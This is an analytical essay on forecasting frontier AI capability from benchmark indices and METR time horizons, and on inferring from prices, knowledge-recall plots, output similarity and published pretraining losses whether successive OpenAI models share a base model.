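A straight line through the two anchor models gives a fairly good forecast of two later scores, though the method is crude. GPT-5 came out 413 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 20 points higher, which is about 18 points a year. Extending the line gives 156.1 for December 11, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and 158.8 for the release of GPT-5.3 Codex eight weeks later. Epoch AI's estimates are 1.0 and 2.6 points lower, at 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 156.2 for GPT-5.3 Codex.

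Choosing which line to extend is harder. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked each against later models. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best overall, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. But several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, and they diverge more the further one extends them.

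METR's time horizon measures a model's capability in hours of human work. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A model usually finishes the tasks several times faster than people do. Its success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

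The curve has two parameters for each model, the 50% horizon h and a steepness β. In a note on its methods, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as

$$H_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4. For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 12 hours and β works out to about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon. Horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so forecasters fit straight lines to the logarithm of the horizon.

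### Predicting Mythos Preview's time horizon

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. A leak had already revealed a tier of models above Opus. METR had published no measurement of the model, but Anthropic had published a chart of its own version of the ECI, which forecasters call the AECI. The AECI uses Epoch AI's method and adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

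A statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI used the chart to make a forecast, in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. Anthropic had printed no table of values, so the consultant read them off the plot. The next step was to take the models that METR had already measured and fit

$$\ln H = a + b \cdot \text{AECI}$$

where H is the time horizon and a and b are constants. The consultant did this once for the 50% horizon and once for the 80% horizon, and then put in the AECI of Mythos Preview. The answers were 40.3 hours and 5.5 hours. For Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, they were 18.8 and 2.6 hours.

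Other published figures can be used to estimate the fitted line's slope, b. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above its earlier trend and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above it. The trend rose by 13.6 points a year, or 0.3 points in the nine days between the two models, so Mythos Preview was about 4.5 points ahead of Opus 4.7. The forecast was 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, 2.14 times as long, which makes b about 0.17. Each additional point on the index therefore increases the forecast horizon by nearly 19%, and about four points double it.

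This makes the forecast very sensitive to errors in the index. The line gives 40 hours for Mythos Preview, but it would give 29 if the model's true value were two points lower and 57 if it were two points higher. An error of that size would not be surprising for a model at the top of the scale, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it. Anthropic warned about this when it published the index.

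The index changed within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated the new model's value from 11 evaluations, down from 25 at earlier launches. All the older values on the chart had also shifted slightly, which the consultant took to mean that Anthropic had recomputed them from the smaller set. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the same regression on the new values gives 33.8 hours and 4.6 hours for Mythos Preview. Its predicted 50% horizon had fallen by 6.5 hours, although the model itself hadn't changed.

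In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) made a rival forecast on the day of the announcement, using a similar index built from the scores that developers publish themselves. The main fit covered 14 models released since OpenAI's o1 and predicted 16.4 hours and 2.7 hours.

METR added its own result on May 8, for an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic launched.

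| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue, April 7 | 16.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| AECI regression, original index | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| AECI regression, recomputed after METR's result | 33.8 hours | 4.6 hours |
| METR's measurement of the early version | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) | 3.1 hours |

The 50% column can't be used to judge between the forecasts, because METR's interval contains all of them. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. After it enlarged the task suite in January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. The consultant had pointed out in advance that the longest task was 30 hours, so nobody should expect METR to report a horizon near 40 hours.

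For the 80% horizon, Donahue's forecast was 13% too low and the original AECI forecast was 77% too high. There is no clear winner without a METR result for the launch version, because both forecasts started from that version's scores and METR had tested an older one. If the launch version's 80% horizon was above about 3.9 hours, the AECI forecast was closer in proportional terms. That is only about a quarter longer than the horizon METR measured for the older version, a difference of little more than one point on the index.

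The AECI regression at 50% had an R² above 0.99 and Donahue's had one of 0.977, yet their 50% forecasts differed by a factor of about 2.5. R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon that the line accounts for. A high value shows only that the line passes close to the models used to draw it, and two quantities that both rise steadily over time will nearly always produce one. A stricter test is to leave some models out of the fit and predict them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, did this, and by Donahue's account the R² was 0.85. The median for single benchmarks was 0.62, so the combined index still predicted much better.

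The choice of curve mattered about as much as the choice of index. Donahue fitted six types of curve to the same 19 models and got results ranging from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on several of the published tests, including 94.5% on GPQA and 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so an index built from those tests may understate its lead.

### How far ahead of trend was it?

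METR's earlier results give a forecast without an index. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% horizon went from 60 minutes to 719, doubling about every 97 days. The 80% horizon went from 12 minutes to 70, doubling about every 137 days. Mythos Preview came 61 days after Opus 4.6, so at those rates its 50% horizon should have been about 18.5 hours and its 80% horizon about 1.6 hours.

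| Measure | Earlier trend | Measured | Lead over trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR 50% horizon (early version) | 18.5 hours | at least 16 hours | unclear |
| METR 80% horizon (early version) | 1.6 hours | 3.1 hours | about 4 months |
| Anthropic's AECI | 13.6 points a year | 5.8 points above the line | about 5 months |
| Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests | straight line since early 2025 | above the line | about 7 months (3 to 13) |

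The same METR evaluation shows a large jump in the 80% horizon, where the tasks are short enough for METR to measure properly, though someone who looked only at the 50% horizon could reasonably have concluded that nothing unusual had happened. The cybersecurity figure comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen tests into an index in the same way as the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also about three months ahead of trend on that index.

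Even within cybersecurity, the size of the jump depends on the skill. Most of the tests in the index measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was much better at this than any earlier model, though the gap was hard to see on older tests because the best models already scored near the maximum. Epoch AI was much less sure how much better the model was at discovering flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

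Forecasters also disagreed about whether the jump meant faster progress from then on. Donahue relays Anthropic's estimate that its models' capabilities were rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it put the bend in the trend line. The range is wide because, with a late bend, the new slope is estimated from very few models released within a couple of months, so one very good model will look like a permanent acceleration. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was almost exactly on the old trend, so a straight-line forecast would have been good enough for a business waiting for the next model it could buy.

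### The jump that more compute should have brought

Some forecasts are based on a model's inputs, such as training compute. In an essay from early 2025, Epoch AI argued that progress had seemed slow since GPT-4 because nearly all later models had used a similar amount of training compute. It expected the next generation to use at least ten times as much, typically around 3 × 10^26 operations, and perhaps a hundred times as much reinforcement learning for reasoning. It therefore predicted a jump at least as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

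The prediction was about right on METR's scale. GPT-4o had a 50% time horizon of 7 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 203 minutes, 29 times as long. Epoch AI later put the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 36 times. GPT-3.5 came between those two, so the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was presumably smaller.

The explanation is weaker, since Epoch AI itself estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 is a better test of scale alone, because it was OpenAI's largest pretraining run at the time and lacked the long reasoning training. It scores 137 on Anthropic's AECI, ten points above GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 scores 149, although its pretraining loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's. These values appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on charts that Anthropic published in December 2026. So reasoning training,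 which the essay treated as an extra, seems to have brought the larger gain.

The essay's more specific predictions for the end of 2025 were too high. Its median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 90%, but the best score was 80.9%. Its forecast for FrontierMath was 75%, but Epoch AI later found errors in 43% of the problems in that benchmark's main set, so even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 57%. The essay also predicted that models would still struggle with long tasks that need sustained planning, but METR's 50% horizon rose from 1 hour to almost 5 between February and November 2025.

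Outsiders usually have to estimate how much compute a model used. The Epoch AI essay's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about twice the compute of GPT-4, was based on chip prices and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that training had cost tens of millions of dollars. But "tens of millions" could mean $20 million or $90 million, a factor of 4.5, and the chips add further uncertainty.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that such public estimates had typically been too high for the company's models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable anywhere, took less than 10^26 operations, and many took considerably less. That is under a third of what the essay had expected of the previous generation. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth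 in capability to better algorithms. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more than 10^26 operations.

Overestimating compute doesn't affect a forecast if every figure is too high by the same factor. Forecasters work with the logarithm of compute, so doubling every figure shifts the whole line sideways without changing its slope. Forecasts go wrong when the error grows over time. Suppose a developer's first model took 10^25 operations and scored 130 on some index, and its second took 3 × 10^25 and scored 140. Outsiders get the first figure right but believe that the second model took 10^26. They conclude that gaining 10 points takes ten times the compute, when it actually took three times. The developer then truthfully announces that its third model took 10^26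 operations. Outsiders think this is the same amount as the second model used and forecast 140 again, but a line through the true figures gives about 150.

The error can also go the other way. A forecaster with a sound trend line will predict far too big a jump if they assume the next model has ten times its real compute. Such errors may partly explain why release dates, which are known exactly, predicted frontier models' scores better than compute did in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues.

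### What forecasters expected in the spring of 2026

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and 3 among the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

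METR published its estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on the survey's nineteenth day, and it already exceeded the public's forecast for December. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours was only 10% higher than METR's estimate. The 80% horizon had doubled every four and a half months over the previous year, and at that pace a 10% increase would take less than three weeks. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months, which is close to METR's trend since 2019. The experts seem to have expected a return to that slower pace.

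Specialists also underestimated progress. In January 2026, when the record 50% time horizon was about 5 hours, a METR researcher forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The old trend implied a bit less than 20, and the researcher raised the figure in case progress had sped up. Within weeks METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and the researcher withdrew the forecast as too low in a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Zvi Mowshowitz gives another example in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November was a factor of about 2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.

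Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* surveyed forecasts for 2025 and found that some of the forecasters who expected the fastest progress overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. On Cybench's hacking tasks, however, models improved faster than the forecasters as a group expected.

The later releases of 2026, however, suggest that the spring forecasts were much too low. On Anthropic's index, Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 169.9. Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model Anthropic had released by early December, scored 179.4. That is a pace of at least 19 points a year, compared with 13.6 before Mythos Preview. Extending the old trend from Fable 5 for six months would have given 176.7, almost three points too low. If four points still double the time horizon, Fable 5.2's horizon is about five times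 as long as Fable 5's. Even if Fable 5 was no better than the early Mythos Preview, Fable 5.2 would then have an 80% horizon of around 16 hours. That figure is very rough, because nobody has tested the relationship between score and horizon that far up the scale. But the panel's experts had given 2030 as the median date for reaching 8 hours, and by this estimate a model passed that mark in 2026.

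## How can outsiders tell whether two models share a base model?

Developers rarely say whether a new model reuses an old base. When they publish the weights, anyone can compare them with an earlier model's. With closed models such as OpenAI's, outsiders have to rely on prices and the models' answers. This evidence can be fairly convincing, but it usually isn't proof. It suggests that OpenAI used one base from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 and a new one for GPT-5.5. The releases between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 are harder to place.

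### Prices, cutoffs and context lengths

OpenAI lists a price, a knowledge cutoff and a *context length* (the amount of text the model can handle at once) for each model it sells to software developers. In 2026 the commentator Vladimir Nesov used these figures to work out which of five releases shared a base model.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Knowledge cutoff | Context length in tokens | Base, in Nesov's view |
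|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $1.25 / $10 | September 30, 2024 | 400,000 | the same as GPT-4o's |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 / $14 | August 31, 2025 | 400,000 | probably new and larger |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | $1.75 / $14 | August 31, 2025 | 400,000 | almost certainly GPT-5.2's |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15 | August 31, 2025 | 1,050,000 | very likely GPT-5.2's |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | December 1, 2025 | 1,050,000 | new and larger |

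GPT-5.2 cost 40% more than GPT-5.1, and its cutoff was eleven months later. Since price is a clue to size, the two changes together suggest a larger base model trained on newer text. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2 on everything in the table. GPT-5.4 cost more but had the same cutoff, and Nesov attributed the higher price to its longer context. The input price rose by 43% and the output price by only 7%, which fits that explanation. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4, with the same context length and a later cutoff. Nesov also used this ancestry to forecast how far GPT-5.5's successors would improve.

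Nesov also cited hardware as a reason to expect a larger model around the time of GPT-5.2. OpenAI had designed GPT-4o for servers with 640 gigabytes of fast memory, and by late 2025 it may have had enough newer servers with 1,400 gigabytes. Press reports on projects code-named Shallotpeat and Garlic also described repairs to OpenAI's pretraining around then. Nesov considered each of these arguments weak but found the combination convincing.

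None of the three listed figures depends only on the base model. A company can raise a price because customers will pay it. Context length can differ between two versions of the same release. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the chat version of GPT-5.2 had the same price as the main version but a context length of only 128,000 tokens.

Models with different bases can have the same training cutoff. Google declares August 2024 for both the 4-billion-weight and 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 models, which can't be the same network. A company can also give an old base a later cutoff by training it on newer text, so the eleven-month jump in GPT-5.2's cutoff doesn't by itself show that it has a new base.

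Knowing how often companies replace their base models would help. There is an economic argument for replacing them every few months. Suppose a company spends $250 million a month running its main model. A new base that costs 40% less to run would save $100 million in the first month, which might already pay for its training. But a new base also takes staff time, and it can disrupt a post-training recipe that the company spent months adjusting to the old one. The old base is also probably unusually good, since the company chose it over others. If GPT-5.1 did descend from GPT-4o, OpenAI built its main models on one base for a year and a half, so the drawbacks of switching may be larger than this simple calculation suggests.

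### What a model remembers, month by month

A more direct method is to test each model on the dates of events that nobody could have predicted, such as deaths. The actor Adan Canto died on January 8, 2024, so a model whose training text ends in 2023 can't have learned the date. The tester asks about many deaths and plots the share of correct answers by month of death.

The curve usually falls gradually, because people keep writing about a death for years. Text collected in December 2024 contains far more about a death in the spring of 2023 than about one in November 2024.

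Two models with the same base should have curves of a similar shape, and a shared odd shape is better evidence than a shared ordinary one. Suppose a hypothetical model, Heron 2, answers correctly about 60% of deaths up to June 2024, 20% of those from July to September, and 45% of those from October to December. A likely cause of the dip is a gap between the text used in pretraining and the newer text added in midtraining. Three more months of reinforcement learning on programming tasks would not create or remove the dip, so if Heron 3 has the same dip in the same months, the two models probably share a base.

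The researcher Daniel Paleka drew such a plot in January 2026. It suggested that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 came from GPT-4o's base with some later data added, and that GPT-5.2 did not. After the release of GPT-5.5, the commenter bhalstead applied Paleka's idea to the newer models and published the code.

In bhalstead's plot, recall for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 dips for late 2023, just after GPT-4o's declared cutoff of October 2023, and rises again for the first half of 2024. Nesov concluded that all four models have the same original base, and that the three later ones may also have had the same midtraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, puts the pretraining losses of GPT-4o and o3 at about 0.904 and 0.902. Such similar losses are also consistent with one base staying in use for a long time.

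GPT-5.2 has no dip in late 2023. Its accuracy falls from about 50% to below 10% and stays there for roughly half a year, even though its declared cutoff is later. Its accuracy for 2022 and 2023 is also lower than that of the older models. GPT-5.4 has a peak in early 2025 that GPT-5.3 lacks. Nesov suggests that OpenAI botched GPT-5.2's midtraining and redid it for the next two releases on the same base. That could be right, but bhalstead was unsure where GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 fit. OpenAI's published losses are evidence against GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 sharing a base, since Mowshowitz reads them as starting to improve with GPT-5.3.

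The plot suggests that most of GPT-5.5's training text ends at the close of 2024, nearly a year before the declared cutoff. This helps rule out the possibility that GPT-5.5 is GPT-4.5, OpenAI's earlier very large model, with much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so the company would hardly have had time to pretrain such a large model on text from December 2024.

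### Objections to the recall plots

GPT-5.2 got about half as many answers right as GPT-5.1. One critic thought OpenAI would never have released a model that recalled so little. The critic suggested that GPT-5.2 had learned to decline questions it couldn't answer, and that the plot counted these refusals as errors. Developers teach models to decline such questions in post-training, so the two models could still share a base model.

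A simple formula shows what to look for:

$$\text{accuracy} = g \times q$$

Here g is the share of questions the model answers, and q is the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose GPT-5.1 answered 90% of the questions and got half of those right, for an accuracy of 45%. If GPT-5.2 had the same knowledge and only declined to answer more often, it would have to answer 45% of the questions or fewer to halve that accuracy. It would probably have to answer even fewer, because it would drop its worst guesses first, which would raise q.

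A follow-up plot showed how often each model guessed on the same questions. GPT-5.2's guess rate had dropped much less than it would have if refusals explained the decline, so most of the decline must have another cause. A real loss of memory would not be very surprising, since developers have little reason to preserve a model's recall of when minor celebrities died. Even some of the old GPT-4 models did better on these questions than the GPT-5 series.

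But a model can give the wrong answer even when it was trained on the right one. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has answered that the year couldn't be 2026 and that any text about 2026 must be fiction. A model that answers as if the date were mid-2024 may likewise reply that someone who died in 2025 is alive, even if its training text included the obituary. Counting refusals wouldn't reveal this problem, because the model does give an answer.

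Enough midtraining on text from 2025 could also fill in the late-2023 dip, because that text still mentions people who died in 2023. GPT-5.2's smooth curve could therefore come from a new base or from GPT-4o's base after unusually long midtraining. The higher price and lower recall of 2022 and 2023 make a new base more likely. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, also described the GPT-5.2 series as having a "new architecture", though that phrase could mean many things.

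Another critic questioned the older part of the family tree, arguing that GPT-4o and GPT-5 almost certainly have different bases and that GPT-5 descends from GPT-4.1. The critic's evidence was that GPT-4o handles text, sound and images in a single network and GPT-5 does not. This objection is weaker because a company can leave a feature out of a product even if the base supports it, and the recall curves already place GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o.

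### Testing recall on known relatives

The best way to test a method is to try it on models whose base models are publicly known. For recall, *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) comes closest to such a test, although its purpose was to find when a model's training data end.

They extracted about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025 and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could have known in advance, roughly seven for each week. They told each model to reply "I don't know" rather than speculate. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 against the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human markers.

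An algorithm called PELT then looks for *changepoints*, dates at which the average score shifts abruptly. It divides the scores into segments so as to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C_i + \beta m$$

where m is the number of changepoints, β is a penalty for each one, and C_i measures how much the scores within segment i vary around their average. Take six scores in order of date: 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0. With no changepoint the average is 1, each score is one point away from it, and the squared distances add up to 6. A changepoint in the middle reduces that to zero. The algorithm accepts the changepoint if β is less than 6. Without the penalty it would put one almost everywhere.

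Changepoints, the dates when a model's scores drop, are often a more reliable guide to its cutoff than the date the developer declares or the one the model gives. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gives its cutoff as September 2021. According to Pęzik and colleagues, OpenAI declares July 2024, but the model's scores drop in September 2023.

Their results include a few models known to share a base. Meta made Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B from one base, and their first changepoints are a week apart and their second are on the same day, September 3, 2023. Updated versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which also share a base, both have a changepoint in the first half of July 2024. V3 also has one in September 2023 that R1 lacks, so models with the same base don't always have all the same changepoints.

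Unrelated models can have changepoints that match just as closely. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini has its changepoints in February and September 2023, the same months as the two Llama models. More than a third of the 35 models, from nine developers, have the February changepoint. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that in Claude Sonnet 4 it could mark the end of the initial pretraining data. That seems doubtful, because nine developers are unlikely to have stopped collecting text in the same month. The questions may get harder at that point, or the web may contain less text about later events.

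This weakens one argument for the recall plots, that models with different bases would almost never have similar curves. A late-2023 dip is good evidence that two models share a base only if other companies' models don't have it. But a full curve contains more detail than one or two changepoints, so the plots by Paleka and bhalstead may separate families better. The Olmo 3 models would be a good test, because the Allen Institute has published which ones share a base.

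The same study also shows that related models can differ in how often they refuse to answer. A Polish group had continued the pretraining of Mistral Small 3.2, a French model. On 252 questions about events after its cutoff, the Polish version usually attempted an answer and got full marks on 20, by luck or through marking errors. The original refused nearly all the questions about 2025, attempted 15 and got every one wrong. Someone who compared only their willingness to answer would have concluded that the two models were unrelated.

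### Family trees from outputs

Other methods ignore facts and compare how models write. In 2024 Nicolas Yax, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Stefano Palminteri introduced PhyloLM, which borrows a measure of genetic distance from biology. They gave models the openings of many texts and recorded how each model continued them. An opening plays the part of a gene, and the possible continuations are its variants. The similarity of two models is

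$$S = \frac{\sum_g \sum_a P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g \sum_a P_1(a \mid g)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_g \sum_a P_2(a \mid g)^2}}$$

where P_1(a | g) is how often the first model continues opening g with a, and P_2 is the same for the second model. The distance between them is −log S, which is zero for identical behaviour.

Suppose one opening has two possible continuations, which one model picks 80% and 20% of the time and a second model picks 60% and 40% of the time. Then S is about 0.94 and the distance is about 0.06. If the second model picked them 20% and 80% of the time, S would be about 0.47 and the distance about 0.75. A standard algorithm from biology turns all the pairwise distances into a family tree.

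PhyloLM has been tested against known ancestry more broadly than any other published method. Yax and colleagues applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models, and the family trees it produced matched the known relationships fairly well. But much of that task consists of telling one developer's models from another's. It is harder to tell whether GPT-5.2 has the same base as GPT-5.1, because OpenAI probably trains successive bases on much the same text and then gives them similar post-training. PhyloLM could easily show two separate bases from one company as close relatives.

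An easier version of the same method compares models' word habits. Every model overuses certain words and phrases compared with human writers. The developer Sam Paech has built trees from lists of these expressions, placing models close together when they overuse the same ones.

Outsiders can also examine the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. A pretrained network works only with the tokens it has learned, so a new tokenizer is a strong sign of a new base model, or at least of heavy retraining. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An unchanged tokenizer is very little evidence of a shared base, because companies keep the same one for several generations.

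*Glitch tokens* are more informative. These are tokens in the tokenizer's list that hardly ever appeared in the training text, so the model may be unable even to repeat them. A model's glitch tokens depend on its training text as well as its tokenizer. In 2024 Yuxi Li and colleagues compared models of the Llama family and found different glitch tokens in models with the same tokenizer. A matching set is therefore some evidence of shared training data, but two separately trained base models might also match if they used the same data.

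### How training on another model's outputs imitates kinship

Developers often train one model on text written by another, which is called *distillation*. The student learns to continue text as the teacher would, and PhyloLM and the word-habit trees measure this similarity. DeepSeek openly trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples made with R1. The resulting models reason and write much like R1, although their base models come from other companies.

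Distillation can also make a model look less like others built on the same base. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, the new version moved in Paech's tree from near OpenAI's models to near Google's Gemini, although its base had not changed. Paech suspected that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. That would explain the move, but DeepSeek didn't confirm the switch.

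Recall tests are harder to fool in this way. A student that reads a million worked mathematics problems picks up the teacher's style but very few dates of death. For example, the updated R1's knowledge of the news ended in the same month as the updated V3's, even though its word habits had changed. A developer that used a teacher's outputs on every subject, including recent events, could still pass on some of the teacher's memory.

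Distillation within one company is harder to detect. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 partly on outputs from GPT-5.4, the two would write alike even if GPT-5.5 had a new base. DeepSeek produced the final version of its V4 model by distilling several specialist models into one, so such training is a realistic possibility.

One unusual test for a shared base model uses distillation. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated data. They made a teacher model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers began to favour owls too, but generally only if it had started from the same base as the teacher.

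GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed preferences to each other, and the paper reports that they have the same starting weights. This agrees with the recall plots, which are a different kind of evidence. The test could in principle settle whether GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 share a base, but running it requires permission to train both models, which an ordinary customer account doesn't include.

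## Does a shared base model reveal what the next version can do?

If two models share a base, a forecaster can expect the newer one to improve mainly in mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check. The size of the improvement is much harder to predict. Vladimir Nesov correctly predicted that the successor to GPT-5.5 would be a stronger model, but he was probably wrong about the base.

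### Nesov's forecast for GPT-5.6

Nesov made the forecast soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI favours what it calls iterative deployment, frequent releases that give the public time to adapt. Nesov thinks the company keeps each step small by giving a new base model only enough reinforcement learning to beat the previous flagship, then adding more in later versions until the next base model is ready.

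Suppose a base model scores 100 on some index with a little reinforcement learning and 110 with a lot, and a better base scores 112 with a little and 122 with a lot. If the four models are released in that order, a customer who has seen only the first three scores may think that progress has slowed, but someone who knows that the third model has a new base would expect another large gain.

A company may also release a new base model with little reinforcement learning simply because it is in a hurry, whatever its views on gradual release. Epoch AI argued that post-training is hard to scale up quickly, and used this to explain why OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model instead of GPT-4.5. Post-training takes many experiments, which cost more on large new models, and good training data, which takes time to collect. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding.

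Nesov concluded that GPT-5.5 was a large new base model with little reinforcement learning, and that it would have considerably stronger successors within months. Nesov expected GPT-5.6 to use the same base. Nesov also predicted that OpenAI would eventually move to an even larger base, and that its first model on that base would be only slightly better than the one before.

The first prediction did well. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in late June, two months after GPT-5.5, and called the top version, Sol, its strongest model. Sol cost the same as GPT-5.5, which also seemed to support the prediction of a shared base. But Sol had a new setting that let it reason for longer, so some of its improvement may have come from extra computation per answer.

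### Checking the family tree against OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. It measured them all on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of the training data. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so adding more of it doesn't change these losses.

OpenAI gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. IT之家 adds 0.876 for GPT-4.5. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a comparison with Microsoft's MAI-2 Base. Microsoft measured that model's loss on OpenAI's dataset at 0.819, close to that of Sol's base, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* mentions the model in the table's last row in connection with OpenAI's mathematical results.

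| Base of | Pretraining loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.82 | 2.27 | 44% |
| A model that made mathematical breakthroughs | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

Mowshowitz reads the chart as placing GPT-5.5 close to GPT-4.5, which means GPT-5.5's loss was probably a bit under 0.88. Loss then fell by nearly 0.06 from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, about 70% as much as it fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. More reinforcement learning can't explain that drop, so OpenAI must have used another base or trained the old one much further. Nesov had allowed for a light refresh with newer text, but this change looks too big to be one.

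So the prediction of a shared base was probably wrong, even though the price hadn't changed. We also can't tell whether GPT-5.5's base had as much room left for improvement as Nesov thought, because OpenAI apparently moved its flagship to a better base.

The rest of Nesov's family tree, which relied on prices, cutoffs and recall tests, gets a mixed result.

| Nesov's inference | Evidence from the losses |
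|---|---|
| OpenAI used GPT-4o's base until GPT-5.1 | Supports it: GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are within 0.002 of one another |
| GPT-5.2 has a new and probably larger base | Weakly against: its loss is close to GPT-4's |
| GPT-5.4 has the same base as GPT-5.2 | Against: losses start to improve with GPT-5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 has a new and larger base | Supports it: its loss is lower than GPT-5.2's |
| GPT-5.6 has the same base as GPT-5.5 | Strongly against: about 0.82 compared with about 0.88 |

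Similar losses are weaker evidence of a shared base than different losses are of separate bases. The losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4o differ by only 0.006, yet the models use different tokenizers and almost certainly have different bases. GPT-5.2 could likewise have a new base that happens to be no better at predicting OpenAI's code.

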